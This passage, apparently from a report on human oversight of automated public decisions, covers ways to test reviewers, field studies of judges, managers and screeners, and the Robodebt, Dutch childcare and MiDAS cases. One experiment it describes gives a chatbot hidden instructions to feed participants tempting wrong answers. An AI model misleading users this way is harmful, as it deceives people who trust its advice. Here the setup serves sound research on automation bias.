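The override rate is one number that depends on three unknowns, so it cannot show whether the second condition holds. That condition is also stricter than it looks, because a good system leaves reviewers few errors to correct and many right recommendations to overturn by mistake. If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 30 per cent of its errors, they do more harm than good once they overturn about 1.6 per cent of its right recommendations.

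The override rate is more useful if the office also knows roughly how often the system errs, perhaps from later audits. Dividing the override rate by the error rate gives the largest share of errors that reviewers could have caught, which they reach only if every override is right. If reviewers override 2 per cent of the system's decisions and 10 per cent are wrong, they have caught at most a fifth of the errors.

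Poland's scheme for profiling the unemployed had an even lower rate. From 2014, software sorted people who registered at job centres into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile, and did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015). If the software had misplaced 5 per cent of people, staff would have corrected at most 12 per cent of its mistakes. The 5 per cent is hypothetical, because there was no agreed way to tell whether a profile was right.

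A rate this low does not prove that staff had no influence. An official who knows which answers lead to which profile can change the result by how she records the interview, and the software will not register an override. Setting staff a target for overrides would produce more of them without making them more accurate.

### Planting errors

A seeded-error test measures c directly by giving reviewers recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many they correct. The office takes closed files whose right answers it has established, attaches a wrong recommendation to some of them and puts them all in the ordinary queue. Reviewers know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are tests. The payment software holds back the results so that no claimant gains or loses money. Airports test security staff similarly, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

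Suppose the reviewers correct 30 of 100 seeded errors. Their estimated correction rate is 30 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 4.6 percentage points. The exact 95 per cent interval is roughly 21 to 40 per cent. If the system makes 50 errors a day on real files, and the seeded errors resemble them, the reviewers leave between 30 and 40 uncorrected each day.

The test measures individual reviewers much less precisely. If each of the five reviewers gets 20 of the seeded files and one of them catches six, the interval for her catch rate runs from 12 to 54 per cent. The results are therefore poor evidence for ranking staff, though they can reasonably be used to compare working conditions. If a lower daily quota raises the catch rate from 30 to 50 per cent, an office needs about 93 seeded errors under each quota to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

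The seeded files should also include correct recommendations, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. This part of the test needs more files. If reviewers overturn none of 100 correct recommendations, the true rate at which they overturn correct ones could still be about 3 per cent. At that rate, they would add more errors than they remove if the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and they catch 30 per cent of those errors. With 300 files and no mistakes, the plausible maximum falls to about 1 per cent.

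The seeded errors have to resemble real ones, such as an income figure from last year's table. They should also be rare, because reviewers who keep finding mistakes will look harder than usual. Spreading 100 seeded errors over 20 working days adds only five a day to a queue of 1,000. The office should also follow some corrections through a test version of the payment software to check that it carries them out.

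### Deciding without the recommendation

Seeding works only where the office can establish the right answer, which it often can't do for questions like whether a claimant's disability prevents her from working. The office can instead test review with blind second decisions, which don't require a known right answer. It draws 100 decided files at random and gives them to other reviewers, who spend the full 20 minutes on each without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. This takes 2,000 minutes, or between five and six reviewer-days.

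Suppose the original reviewers agreed with the system on 98 of the 100 files, and the blind reviewers agree with it on 83. The original reviewers may have accepted about 15 outcomes that a colleague with more time would have rejected. But reviewers also disagree with each other, so the office needs a second blind reviewer for each file. If the two blind reviewers differ on only four files, the system disagrees with staff much more often than staff disagree with each other. If they differ on 17, the two rates are about the same.

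An office can measure how much the recommendation changes decisions by randomly withholding it from reviewers. If the office already does this for some files to keep reviewers alert, it can use those files for the test. Suppose the office hides the recommendation for 60 applicants the system would have refused, and reviewers refuse 42 of them. When reviewers can see the recommendation, they refuse 59 out of every 60 such applicants, so seeing it accounts for about 17 refusals in 60. If they had refused 58 without seeing it, they would have been reaching nearly the same decisions as the system on their own. Reviewers need the same amount of time for both groups of files, or the difference could partly reflect longer review.

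Existing records are sometimes enough to test whether human review changes decisions. Suppose the system recommends a grant for applicants who score above 0.70. Applicants who score 0.69 and 0.71 are nearly alike, so reviewers who judged independently would approve about the same share of each group. A sharp jump in the approval rate at 0.70 therefore shows that the recommendation influenced the reviewers.

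### Judges who followed some of the advice

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) used such a threshold to study judges in Virginia. In the early 2000s, the state's courts began scoring the risk that people convicted of nonviolent felonies would reoffend. Below a certain score, the sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison, but judges made the final decision.

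Defendants who only just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who only just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative received one, so Virginia's judges clearly did not rely on the instrument uncritically. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) criticises many studies for assuming, without evidence, that officials such as judges do.

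Many of the judges' departures from the score's recommendations were lenient decisions for young defendants. The score rated these defendants as high-risk because age strongly predicts reoffending, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Adopting the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the relative increase was 15 points.

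Supporters hoped the reform would improve public safety and reduce incarceration, but Stevenson and Doleac, in the version published in 2024, detected neither effect. Strict adherence to the risk scores would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether the judges' overrides made outcomes worse therefore depends on how much weight youth should have in sentencing, which a risk score cannot determine.

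Other departures are harder to defend. In the courts where the score had the most influence, racial disparities grew after its adoption, partly because judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study by a researcher named Ho, which found that when the system recommended probation for low-risk offenders, judges refused alternatives to incarceration disproportionately often for Black defendants. Ho also concluded that following the recommendations reduced incarceration and reoffending. A court that only counted overrides would not distinguish leniency towards a 19-year-old from unequal treatment by race.

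### Hiring managers who overruled a test

The clearest evidence that overriding can make outcomes worse comes from hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

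Half of the workers whose employment at these firms had ended had stayed no more than 99 days, and they spent much of that time in paid training. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25 per cent longer. Hoffman and colleagues then studied 445 managers who hired about 91,000 people with the test in place. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant for the same jobs went unhired. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made.

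Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse workers. Workers stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time when the manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when an interview revealed something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

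The researchers also compared red-rated hires with applicants whom managers had passed over in their favour but who got a job later. The green-rated applicants in this group stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red-rated hires, and the yellow-rated ones about 12 per cent longer. Green-rated applicants passed over for yellow-rated ones also seemed to stay longer than those hires, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. In the firms that measured output per hour, workers hired by managers who made more exceptions were no more productive, so managers do not appear to have been trading longer stays for higher productivity.

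The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow-rated applicant after every green-rated one had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green-rated applicants as jobs, where this error was less likely. It may not apply to skilled work or teamwork, where an interview may reveal more. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of the good ones. Still, these managers had real authority, and on average they used it to make worse choices than the test recommended.

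### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used the same freedom better. They take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which the county should investigate. A computer model shows them a score for the risk to the child. A technical fault caused the software to calculate some scores from wrong inputs. Researchers could later work out the scores it should have shown, so the fault created something close to a seeded-error test on real cases.

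*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that child welfare screeners' decisions changed after the county introduced a risk-scoring tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model would have calculated from the right inputs, and even that corrected score may have been a poor guide to whether the child was in danger.

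The screeners and the hiring managers may have had different results because they had different information. A screener hears the caller's account and can look up the family's records, so she may notice when a score does not fit the case. The managers had interviews and CVs, which may reveal little about how long someone will stay in a routine job. Two studies cannot prove this explanation, but an office can test it by checking whether reviewers catch more seeded errors when they have evidence that contradicts the recommendation.

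### Experiments with a chatbot

Most of these field studies concern scores. Language models give advice in fluent prose, with reasons, which could make people more likely to accept it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

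In the first experiment, 359 people worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way. Participants could ask it anything, and they typed in their own answers.

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time.

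| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 79.8 per cent figure somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence. People without a chatbot got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by choosing the same tempting answer. Participants who would have made that mistake alone still count as having followed the advice. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and shows that the error rate rose by about 14 percentage points across all puzzles. If the chatbot made no difference when people left it closed, this amounts to about 27 points on the puzzles where they used it.

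People with access to the chatbot, which was right half the time, solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles overall, more than those who worked alone. On these figures, access would have helped as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36 per cent of the time, assuming people's behaviour did not change with its accuracy. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. The danger for an institution is that reviewers who defer add little protection against the system's failures, which they are there to catch.

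The participants worked on puzzles with little at stake and were not professionals checking files in their own field. The chatbot was wrong far more often than any office would tolerate. Professional reviewers might notice more errors than the participants did because they know the work, or fewer because errors in a good system are rare.

### Changes to the task

Shaw and Nave also tested whether changes to the task affected reliance. In their second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. With the chatbot, people followed wrong advice about three-quarters of the time, whether or not they had a time limit. Giving reviewers more time should therefore help them reach better answers of their own, but on this evidence it might not make them more sceptical of the AI's advice.

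Pay and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

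Reviewers rarely get such feedback, because appeals take months and seldom reveal wrongful grants. But the office knows the right answer for a seeded file and can show it to the reviewer as soon as she signs. The test could then also train reviewers, as long as the office does not give anyone the same file twice.

Another approach is to make people think before they can rely on the machine. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of doing this with 199 people, such as asking for their own answer first or making them wait for the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding an explanation did, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an office that adopts one can expect complaints, and perhaps attempts to click through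 it. Reviewers with 1.8 minutes per file could easily type a first answer without reading anything.

Explanations alone often fail to improve human review. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, conclude from earlier research that neither explanations nor confidence scores have reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. The chatbot in the Wharton experiments gave a reason with every wrong answer, and people mostly accepted the answers. An explanation that doesn't help a reviewer catch an error may still help a claimant contest the decision.

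Warnings about automation bias have had mixed results. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) studied people who monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid. Training that covered automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions from the aid, but it did not help them notice problems the aid had failed to report. In the benefits office, such training might help reviewers reject a wrong refusal but not help them notice an allowance the system left out.

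In the same experiment, two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Adding a second signature to each decision may therefore achieve little. However, the crews worked side by side, so this result is not evidence against using a second reviewer who decides without seeing the first one's answer.

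## What happened in public agencies that automated decisions

Courts, auditors and journalists revealed that human checks had stopped working at agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan, after the agencies had demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. An agency that runs seeded-error tests or blind second decisions can discover such a failure before many people lose money. Only the Dutch agency used machine learning. The Australian system applied a fixed formula, and Michigan's also used fixed rules, according to the lawsuits over it.

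### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran several versions of a programme usually called Robodebt from early 2015 to late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department. DHS used the programme to demand repayment from welfare recipients who appeared to have under-reported their wages. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a royal commission into the programme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview chapter of the commission's findings.

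The software compared the income a recipient had declared to DHS with the wages her employer had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and she did not explain why, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period it covered, often a whole year, and treated the result as her earnings for each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. The software averages her wages over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rules), the software calculates that DHS overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. A 10 per cent penalty brings the debt to A$6,435. She owes nothing, because her legal entitlement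 depended on what she earned in each fortnight.

DHS had compared the same records for years, but only to decide which files to examine. A compliance officer then checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required her employers to give more specific payment details. Robodebt removed the officer from most cases and treated the employer's figure as proof of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. She might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months.

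Many people never answered the letters, because they had moved or thought their dealings with the department were long over. In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. People who logged in could confirm that their yearly wage was right without being warned that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

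LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that in November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging did not comply with the legislation. A February 2015 briefing to ministers still mentioned that the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The committee had the formal authority to reject averaging, but the proposal gave it no reason to do so.

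The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had another chance to stop the scheme in 2017. DSS gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion but falsely said that DHS had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years.

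Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove them. Terry Carney, a law professor, made one of the first of these rulings in March 2017. DHS complied with each ruling but kept averaging other recipients' income. An appeal by DHS might have produced a ruling from the tribunal's higher tier, but DHS did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, so other recipients could not easily find out that someone had already won.

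In August 2018 an outside law firm gave DSS draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but DSS never had the advice finalised. Two recipients then took their cases to the Federal Court. In one, DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the responsible minister announced that the practice would stop. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, with a court declaration that matched the Solicitor-General's conclusion.

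The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, estimates that DHS raised debts against about 433,000 people, but Eureka Street's *Robodebt* puts the number at 526,000. Eureka Street also puts the scheme's net cost at A$565.2 million, against expected savings of A$1.7 billion. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

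Nobody has established an error rate for Robodebt. Debts calculated only by averaging income had no lawful basis, but some of the people issued with them may have been overpaid benefits, and the Royal Commission could not tell how many.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents an allowance towards the cost of nurseries and childminders. About 583,000 households were receiving it when Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated the scheme. Benefits, a department of the tax administration, paid the allowance and recovered it from parents it thought ineligible.

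According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the department used a machine-learning model from April 2013 to November 2019 to choose which applications its staff should check. Staff had built the model from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Every month it gave each pending decision a risk score between 0 and 1, and staff checked as many of the highest-scoring ones as they had time for. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. The model's factors included income, the distance between home and nursery, how much of the cost the parent paid, and whether the parent had Dutch nationality.

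A hypothetical single mother has a low income and no Dutch passport, and pays only a small part of the nursery's bill herself. All four characteristics tended to go with high scores. When she asks for more hours of childcare, the model puts her file in the queue for checking. The department withholds the increase while a reviewer asks for her contracts and receipts. If she fails to send one, or the department fails to register it, the reviewer may wrongly conclude that she has not met the conditions.

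The consequences for parents depended on a rule separate from the model. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes the department's "all or nothing" approach, under which a parent who had paid only part of her own contribution could lose the entire allowance. If she had received €6,000 and failed to pay €200 of the nursery's bill, she owed the department the full €6,000. If officials also thought malice or gross negligence likely, they refused her a personal repayment plan, and she had to pay €250 a month for two years. Parents who could not keep up risked having their cars seized and their homes sold.

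The reviewers who checked these files saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. This blind review kept them from copying the model, but it also left them with no specific suspicion to confirm or dismiss. And a reviewer who found a small mistake could not keep the correction small. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation and is also the highest court for most disputes with the government, had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet rejected it, effectively arguing that the benefits service had to operate like a machine and that exceptions would get in the way.

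The model may also have learned from the department's mistakes. Its developers regularly updated it with the results of completed checks, including checks on files the model had picked. If reviewers recorded a lost receipt as an incorrect application, the next version could rate similar parents as riskier. The developers added some randomly selected files, which would have reduced this effect. The ministry conceded that it could not rule out bias, but pointed out that people with low incomes receive the largest allowances and so would appear among the high-risk cases anyway.

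The case that did most to expose the scandal started with an anti-fraud team, not the model. The tax administration set up the team in 2013 to pursue organisers of large-scale fraud, such as dishonest childminding agencies. The team stopped payments to every parent who used a suspected agency, sometimes without warning, before anyone had investigated the parents individually. Officials accepted that this would hit law-abiding parents. The National Ombudsman's August 2017 report concerned 232 families from one such operation, which the department called CAF 11.

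In both kinds of case, the burden of proof had moved to parents, who had to show that every contract, invoice and payment was correct, often without knowing what the department suspected. The administrative courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The inquiry blamed the courts as well as the tax administration, the cabinet and parliament.

It is still unclear how many parents the department treated wrongly. DutchNews.nl (2021) wrote that the authorities had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, and that the government had promised them at least €30,000 each. The compensation scheme later paid many more people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a report in the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of those compensated were not victims. NRC relied on internal documents and seven people closely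 involved. At €30,000 each, these payments would come to €600 million.

No error rate exists for the model either, but the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) ruled that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

### MiDAS in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went further than the other two because its decisions included accusations of fraud. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced it in October 2013. It decided who qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had cheated, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Bridge Michigan describes it as designed to operate without human oversight.

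In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how MiDAS worked, taking the claimants' allegations as true for the purpose of the appeal. When a claimant's records did not match her employer's, MiDAS sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she did not reply within ten days, it issued a finding of fraud. The claimants also alleged that the software spread a person's earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter, which would create the same false discrepancies as averaging did in Australia. Michigan law allowed a penalty of four times the benefits in question, plus interest.

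Grant Bauserman, whose case reached the Michigan Supreme Court, claimed benefits after losing his job in 2013. In December 2014 the agency found that he had committed fraud and demanded nearly $20,000. It took his tax refunds the following summer and did not accept that the finding was wrong until September 2015. Until then, he had to prove that he had not lied, and the agency could collect the money before he had done so.

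Of the three places, only Michigan has a measured error rate. The agency re-examined a first batch of fraud findings that the computer had made and found that 93 per cent were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives the result of the full review, which separated the findings the computer made alone from those in which a person had taken part.

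| Fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 | Number | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 of the agency's fraud findings were wrong. The error rates cover only people the agency accused, not everyone who claimed benefits, and they exclude any fraud that MiDAS failed to detect. The error rate was half as high when staff were involved, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so staff may have handled the clearer ones. Even with staff involved, more than four in ten findings were wrong. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) also reports that the agency had reversed 47.5 per cent of the cases it reviewed that year, out of about 28,000 awaiting review.

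The agency's managers could have stopped the automatic findings at any time by requiring an employee to approve each one. In the autumn of 2015, they announced that employees would double-check the results. By then, claimants had sued in federal court and local journalists had spent months reporting on false accusations. A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency still needed to explain better why it was accusing people. Michigan agreed to broader reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action, Bridge Michigan reports.

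### How long the warnings took to work

| | Robodebt | Dutch all-or-nothing recoveries | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dated internal warning | November 2014 | August 2013 | Unclear |
| First outside finding against the practice | Tribunal rulings, by March 2017 | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | State audits, 2016 |
| Court ruling that settled the matter | Federal Court, November 2019 | Council of State, October 2019 | Michigan Supreme Court, July 2022, on damages |
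| End of the practice | November 2019 | October 2019 | Autumn 2015, for findings without staff |

The Australian scheme lasted five years after the first warning, and the Dutch practice lasted just over six. In the Dutch case, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs warned their minister that recovering the full allowance was a very severe penalty for parents misled by advertisements for "free childcare". A deputy ombudsman also asked about the childcare model's nationality indicator in 2013. After the department explained it, he replied that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The indicator stayed in the model until October 2018.

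Rulings and reports that were not binding beyond the individual case changed little. Robodebt continued for about two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling, and the Dutch all-or-nothing approach continued for two years and two months after the Ombudsman's report. Both ended within weeks once a court had ruled on the practice itself or was about to. The Dutch courts were partly responsible for the delay there, because the Council of State could have reached its 2019 conclusion in any of the similar cases it had heard over the previous decade.

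Michigan's MiDAS was the most automated of the three systems, but its fully automatic fraud findings lasted only about two years. The agency could restore staff checks without waiting for a court judgment. Compensation took much longer, and the class-action settlement came seven years after the promise of human checks. Unlike the other two cases, Michigan's had no public inquiry, so it is hard to know who inside the agency raised concerns, or when.

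### Signs that were visible early

Officials included the savings in their plans before anyone knew whether the debts were real. In its May 2015 budget, the Australian government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and DHS rolled out the scheme without properly evaluating its pilots. The Dutch tax administration received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the sum every year by cutting incorrect awards, and managers ran the department on that basis until 2019. An agency in this position loses part of its budget when it accepts that a parent's claim was correct. The UAE's 50 per cent target puts similar pressure on ministries, although it measures adoption rather than money.

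The planned volume was also too large for human review from the start. DHS had identified 866,857 possible overpayments, and its officers had previously examined about 20,000 files a year. At that pace the work would have taken 43 years. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

DHS also told compliance officers to direct callers back to the website, even though the officers could have sorted out a discrepancy by telephone. A more recent Australian tool, which sets the level of home care for older people, restricts staff more directly. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a report from Vietnam's state news agency, covers a study of the tool published in November 2026 by the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation. The tool frequently underestimated what people needed, and assessors were not allowed to correct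 its results.

DHS also learned from appeals but did not change its practice. An agency that quietly concedes every strong case can have statistics that look as good as those of an agency that wins most of its appeals. Anyone checking for this needs to know why people won and whether the agency then looked for others in the same position. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-tier rulings that involve significant points of law and setting up a system to bring them to senior officials' attention.

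Bad news disappeared from documents as they moved upwards. The February 2015 briefing included the need for new legislation, but the proposal of 3 March omitted it. A reader comparing the two drafts would have seen the omission. In the Netherlands, the department evaluated its model during those years only for its technical performance, the handling of selected files and the money it brought in. The ministry later admitted that nobody had reflected enough on the model's purpose or on the people it selected.

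Other agencies book savings early and settle appeals without a scandal, so none of these signs proves that control has been lost. But they are easy to check for, and three of them (the budget line, the planned volume and the response rate in the pilots) were available in Australia before the full launch.

### Whether ministers and officials kept control

Ministers and senior officials arguably kept their authority over these agencies' decisions rather than handing it to machines, and used software to carry out a harsh policy on a scale that caseworkers could not have managed.

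The Australian evidence mostly suggests that officials kept control of the system. The software had real authority over individual cases, because it set debts that no official had considered. But officials chose averaging, left the telephone number off the letters and kept the Ombudsman from seeing legal advice. They could also stop the system when they wanted to. DHS paused it in January 2017 to make improvements, and a minister ended the averaging in November 2019 with an announcement. If the software had taken control, there should be examples of officials trying and failing to change how it worked. The Royal Commission instead described public servants going to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

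It is harder to say which people were in control. Ministers set the goal, but officials decided what Cabinet learned about the method. Cabinet resembled the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, who approves whatever her better-informed subordinate proposes, except that these officials were trying to give the ministers what the ministers seemed to want. After the press coverage of December 2016, ministers could no longer claim not to know about the harm. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports the Royal Commission's finding that one minister, Alan Tudge, used the media to counter-attack critics even though he knew about the scheme's failures.

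Australia's two Robodebt investigations reached different conclusions about some individuals. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015, had failed in his ministerial responsibility by not asking obvious questions about whether the scheme was legal. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services (DHS), knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, as IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* recounts. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared both of corrupt conduct, along with two other officials. It considered a narrower question than the Royal Commission did, since a minister can neglect his duty without being corrupt. It found that Mark Withnell of DHS had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services (DSS) while they prepared the proposal, and that Serena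 Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. These findings support the view that officials shaped what their superiors and overseers knew, but do not show that Morrison or Campbell directed the deception.

In the Netherlands, successive ministers testified that they had not known how the tax administration was treating parents. The inquiry found that the information reaching them was poor, and that a ministerial committee on fraud, chaired by Prime Minister Mark Rutte, had virtually no influence over the department's methods. But the committee had called for a hard line, and Rutte conceded that this might have made staff feel they could cross boundaries. Ministers also did not follow up on warnings they received. These findings suggest shared responsibility more than central direction.

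The inquiry barely covered the risk model, because the House of Representatives had left risk profiles out of its remit. The best evidence that authority moved to a machine comes from the ministry's account. Each update changed how much weight the model gave to a parent's characteristics, and for years nobody examined the overall pattern of who ended up in the queue. Managers kept the power to change the model and eventually removed the nationality indicator, but for most of that time the model determined whom the department suspected. The law, the courts and the department's managers determined what happened to those parents afterwards.

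A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), examined how the scandal could have happened. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), it found that digitisation and staff cuts had left people with less help filling out forms, while stricter laws punished their mistakes more severely. Both changes could harm people even without a risk model.

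Michigan comes closest to a real transfer of authority, since for almost two years the software could find someone guilty of fraud and start collecting the money without an official reviewing the case. The audits and the case review establish that the findings were mostly wrong, but not who chose to run the system this way or what those people knew about its errors, so it is unclear whether managers intended the result or failed to notice it. The agency's later difficulties suggest some loss of control over the system itself. In its response to an audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that its ageing system and dependence on its vendor limited its ability to make necessary changes.

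### The manual reviews before Robodebt

The closest thing to a successful case for comparison is DHS itself before 2015. It already used automated matching, and the matches were no more reliable than they were later, but staff handled them differently.

| | Manual reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| What a mismatch meant | A reason to open the file | Evidence of a debt |
| Who had to get the missing wage details | DHS, using its legal powers over employers | The recipient |
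| If the recipient did not reply | The officer asked the employer | The software averaged her income |
| Which cases the department pursued | About 20,000 a year with the strongest signs of overpayment | Hundreds of thousands of discrepancies |

The officers who did the manual reviews could obtain facts that the computer lacked, like the child-welfare screeners who resisted faulty scores, and they had few enough cases to do so. The Royal Commission thought that these reviews had probably recovered most of the money worth recovering, because the department chose the files with the largest discrepancies. If so, many of the debts that Robodebt added were small or not owed at all.

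The comparison is limited because nobody appears to have tested how often the compliance officers were wrong, and they sometimes used averaging too, though in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. The old process also left most discrepancies unexamined, and a government that believes overpayment is widespread will not accept that for long. DHS could have examined more of them by hiring more officers or by automating its requests to employers. Either option would have kept the burden of proof on the department but reduced the savings already counted in the budget.

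## Finding out who controls the system and whether it can be replaced

Michigan's unemployment agency could restore staff checks by itself, but its dependence on a vendor limited how far it could change the software. Before anything goes wrong, an institution can find out which changes it could make alone. It has to establish who holds each part of configuration authority, and whether it could keep operating if any of them changed or withdrew the system.

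### Tracing configuration authority

A list of everything about the system that somebody could change is a better place to start than the organisation chart, which lists people rather than settings. The list includes the trained model, the instructions it receives, the thresholds that turn scores into outcomes, the data, the actions the system may take without a person, and whether it runs at all. For each item, the institution then asks who is supposed to be able to change it, who actually can, who last did, and whether anyone else had to know.

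Contracts and job descriptions show who is supposed to control the system. The software's access list shows who can actually change the threshold, whatever their job title, and the change log shows who has changed it. In the benefits office, the rules might require the head of benefits to approve every new threshold. The access list might show four accounts that can edit it, including one belonging to a contractor who left in the spring, and the log might show that an analyst made the last six changes without approval.

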